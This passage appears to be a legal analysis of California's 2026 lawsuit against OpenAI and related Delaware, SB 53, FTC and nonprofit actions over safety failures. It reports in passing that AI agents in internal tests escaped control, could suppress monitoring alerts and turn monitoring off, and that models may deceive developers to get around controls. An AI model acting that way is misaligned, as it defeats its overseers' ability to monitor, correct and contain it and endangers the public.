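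Bonta named both the nonprofit and the company, and refers to them together as "OpenAI". He will have to show what the nonprofit itself did, because a parent organization is not normally liable just for choosing a subsidiary's directors. The nonprofit's natural defense is that it makes grants while the company runs the tests, which is close to what Bret Taylor said at the Musk trial. But the nonprofit promised Bonta in the memorandum that the SSC would oversee model development. If it now emphasizes how closely the committee supervised testing, it will give the state evidence that the nonprofit took part.

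A penalty against the nonprofit would also come out of charitable assets, which Bonta's office is supposed to protect. Including the nonprofit makes more sense as a way to get an injunction against it. A judge who accepted that weak supervision had contributed to the violations could then order the nonprofit to hire technical staff for the SSC.

### Why the state did not rely on the mission

To win a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, Bonta would have had to prove what the directors knew and how they decided, and then overcome the business judgment rule or show bad faith. Under section 17200, he can win without proving what any director knew, because the business judgment rule does not excuse a company from the laws that protect outsiders.

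The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity that signed the memorandum, which sets no fines, whereas consumer protection law lets the state sue the company directly and seek a penalty. Suing under that law also spares Bonta from asking a San Francisco judge to apply Delaware law to the directors or to enforce a mission that no court has yet enforced against OpenAI.

He may also have wanted to avoid questions about his own role in the restructuring deal. In May, during the Musk trial, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI (2026) urged him to revisit the deal. It also wanted him to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. A lawsuit claiming that the nonprofit had failed to supervise the company would have led people to ask why he had accepted that arrangement a year earlier. There is no direct evidence that this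 influenced him, and the ordinary legal advantages are enough to explain his choice.

The choice has a drawback for anyone who wants the mission enforced, because in its complaint the state does not ask the court to decide whether the company's directors considered only the mission when they dealt with safety, or whether the SSC did its job. Even if the state won every claim, the same people would still run both boards.

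The case could still help a later charity claim. It lets the state use the court's power to compel documents and testimony, which may show what the directors were told. Bonta reserved his other rights in the memorandum, and he has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. But a settlement could prevent such a claim. OpenAI would presumably want a release covering every claim about the 2026 incidents, and if Bonta agreed to one that included charity law, the question of the directors' duties would fall mostly to Delaware.

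### The information OpenAI allegedly withheld

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* adds that his office cannot tell how large the problem is because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

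These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. It gave the state a count of more than 80 losses of control, which NPR notes is higher than the number it had disclosed publicly. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, and large companies often take months to produce documents. But a complete list of incidents should not take months if OpenAI already had a count.

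Bonta could have tried to use the memorandum here. It entitles his office to quarterly meetings with senior people from the company. A refusal to discuss known incidents at those meetings would be a fairly simple breach to prove. A claim based on the subpoenas alone would be weaker, because the memorandum does not cover every question his office might ask.

The allegation does not prove that OpenAI also kept the SSC uninformed, since a company has more reason to be guarded with an official who may sue it than with its own directors. But the committee cannot compel testimony, and it depends on many of the same executives and employees for information. Someone investigating the directors would find it useful to know whether the committee's members had seen the full list. If they had, they would have to explain what they did about it. If not, the company had let its safety committee go without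 a figure that it later gave to a prosecutor.

Lawsuits like this one may also make companies less willing to disclose problems, because much of the complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites one from early October in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish less. That is a good argument for making such reports compulsory, because a company would then gain nothing by keeping quiet.

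### Delaware and the nonprofit's directors

Jennings is better placed than Bonta to ask about the directors. Their duties come from Delaware law, she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and her decision not to oppose the restructuring depended on OpenAI's safety commitments.

Her subpoena is a stronger step than the letter she sent in 2024 to begin her review of the restructuring. It concerns the company's conduct around the Hugging Face attack, and it does not commit her to a case under charity law, since Delaware also has a consumer fraud law. To bring a claim about the mission, she would need to establish when the SSC first heard that agents had escaped, whether anyone consulted it before the tests resumed on July 7, and whether the company's directors discussed revenue or a release date when they discussed safety. Most of this would be in the committee's minutes and the briefings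 it received.

Those records could also end the inquiry. If they show that executives told the committee late and the committee then demanded changes, the directors probably did their duty and the executives are at fault. Jennings would have a much better case against the directors if the committee had known about the escapes in June and never discussed them. Even then, she would have to ask for a remedy that changes how the nonprofit works, such as independent staff or more directors who serve only on its board.

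### SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the law that most directly addresses what went wrong. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which the developer pays, not its executives or directors. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum under section 17200.

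The Act may nevertheless cover little of what happened in 2026. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that most of its 80 or more cases met neither test.

The duty to follow a published framework also depends on what the developer publishes, and penalties for breaking that framework give the developer a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework applies to models used inside the company and requires OpenAI to stop developing a model with critical capabilities until it has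 adequate safeguards. The newer framework mostly concerns models released to the public and omits the commitment to stop. The Hugging Face attack came from internal tests, so the promises it most obviously calls into question are largely in the Preparedness Framework, which carries less legal risk.

SB 53's whistleblower rules could be more useful. They bar a developer from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. Those employees can sue if the developer retaliates. NPR reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up, and his office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. One engineer with the internal incident log could give the state more information than its subpoenas have produced. But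 the rules don't protect employees outside the safety teams, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The federal inquiry and the nonprofits' lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Reports of a wider FTC probe into OpenAI and other developers appeared a day before Bonta announced his subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

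The FTC can bring cases against individuals who took part in or controlled a deceptive practice, so an executive who made false assurances about testing could be personally at risk. It has much less power over the nonprofit's board, because the FTC Act generally covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. The FTC could order the company to test models more safely, but it would have no particular reason to ask whether the SSC was independent.

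On November 12, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers in San Francisco, seeking an order that would stop the companies from developing more advanced AI. Like Bonta, they rely on California's unfair competition law, but as private plaintiffs they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. An organization can sometimes meet that requirement by showing that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the problem. The plaintiffs would still have to persuade a judge to halt an entire industry's research, which is far more than Bonta asked for, and courts usually leave decisions of that size to legislatures.

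Public Citizen had earlier tried to use charity law. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, it argued that OpenAI had plainly been functioning as a for-profit enterprise since at least November 2023. It asked both officials to reject the plan for the nonprofit's stake because it had no standing to enforce the nonprofit's purpose itself. Public Citizen can bring its new lawsuit without anyone's permission, but even a complete victory would not settle what duties the nonprofit's directors have.

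| Route | Executives personally | The company | The nonprofit and its board |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | Not named, but the state has left room for 100 more defendants | Yes | The nonprofit is a defendant, but its directors are not |
| Delaware's inquiry | Possibly, as officers who owe fiduciary duties | Yes | Yes, and Delaware has the clearest authority over the directors |
| SB 53 | No penalties | Yes | Not directly, though directors must receive whistleblower reports |
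| FTC inquiry | Yes, as witnesses and possibly as defendants | Yes | Probably not |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Not its target | Yes | Only through the effect of an order on the company |

Other states have also chosen consumer law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI on October 14 over ChatGPT's design and its risks to children and other vulnerable users. In a separate case, the Florida Attorney General's Office is trying to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless and willful conduct.

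Florida's case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, not the escape of test models, but California could use the same approach if it found that Altman had personally approved the tests or the assurances about them. California would need evidence of what he knew between the first warning signs in late May and the attack in July, but would not have to show that he had breached a duty to the nonprofit.
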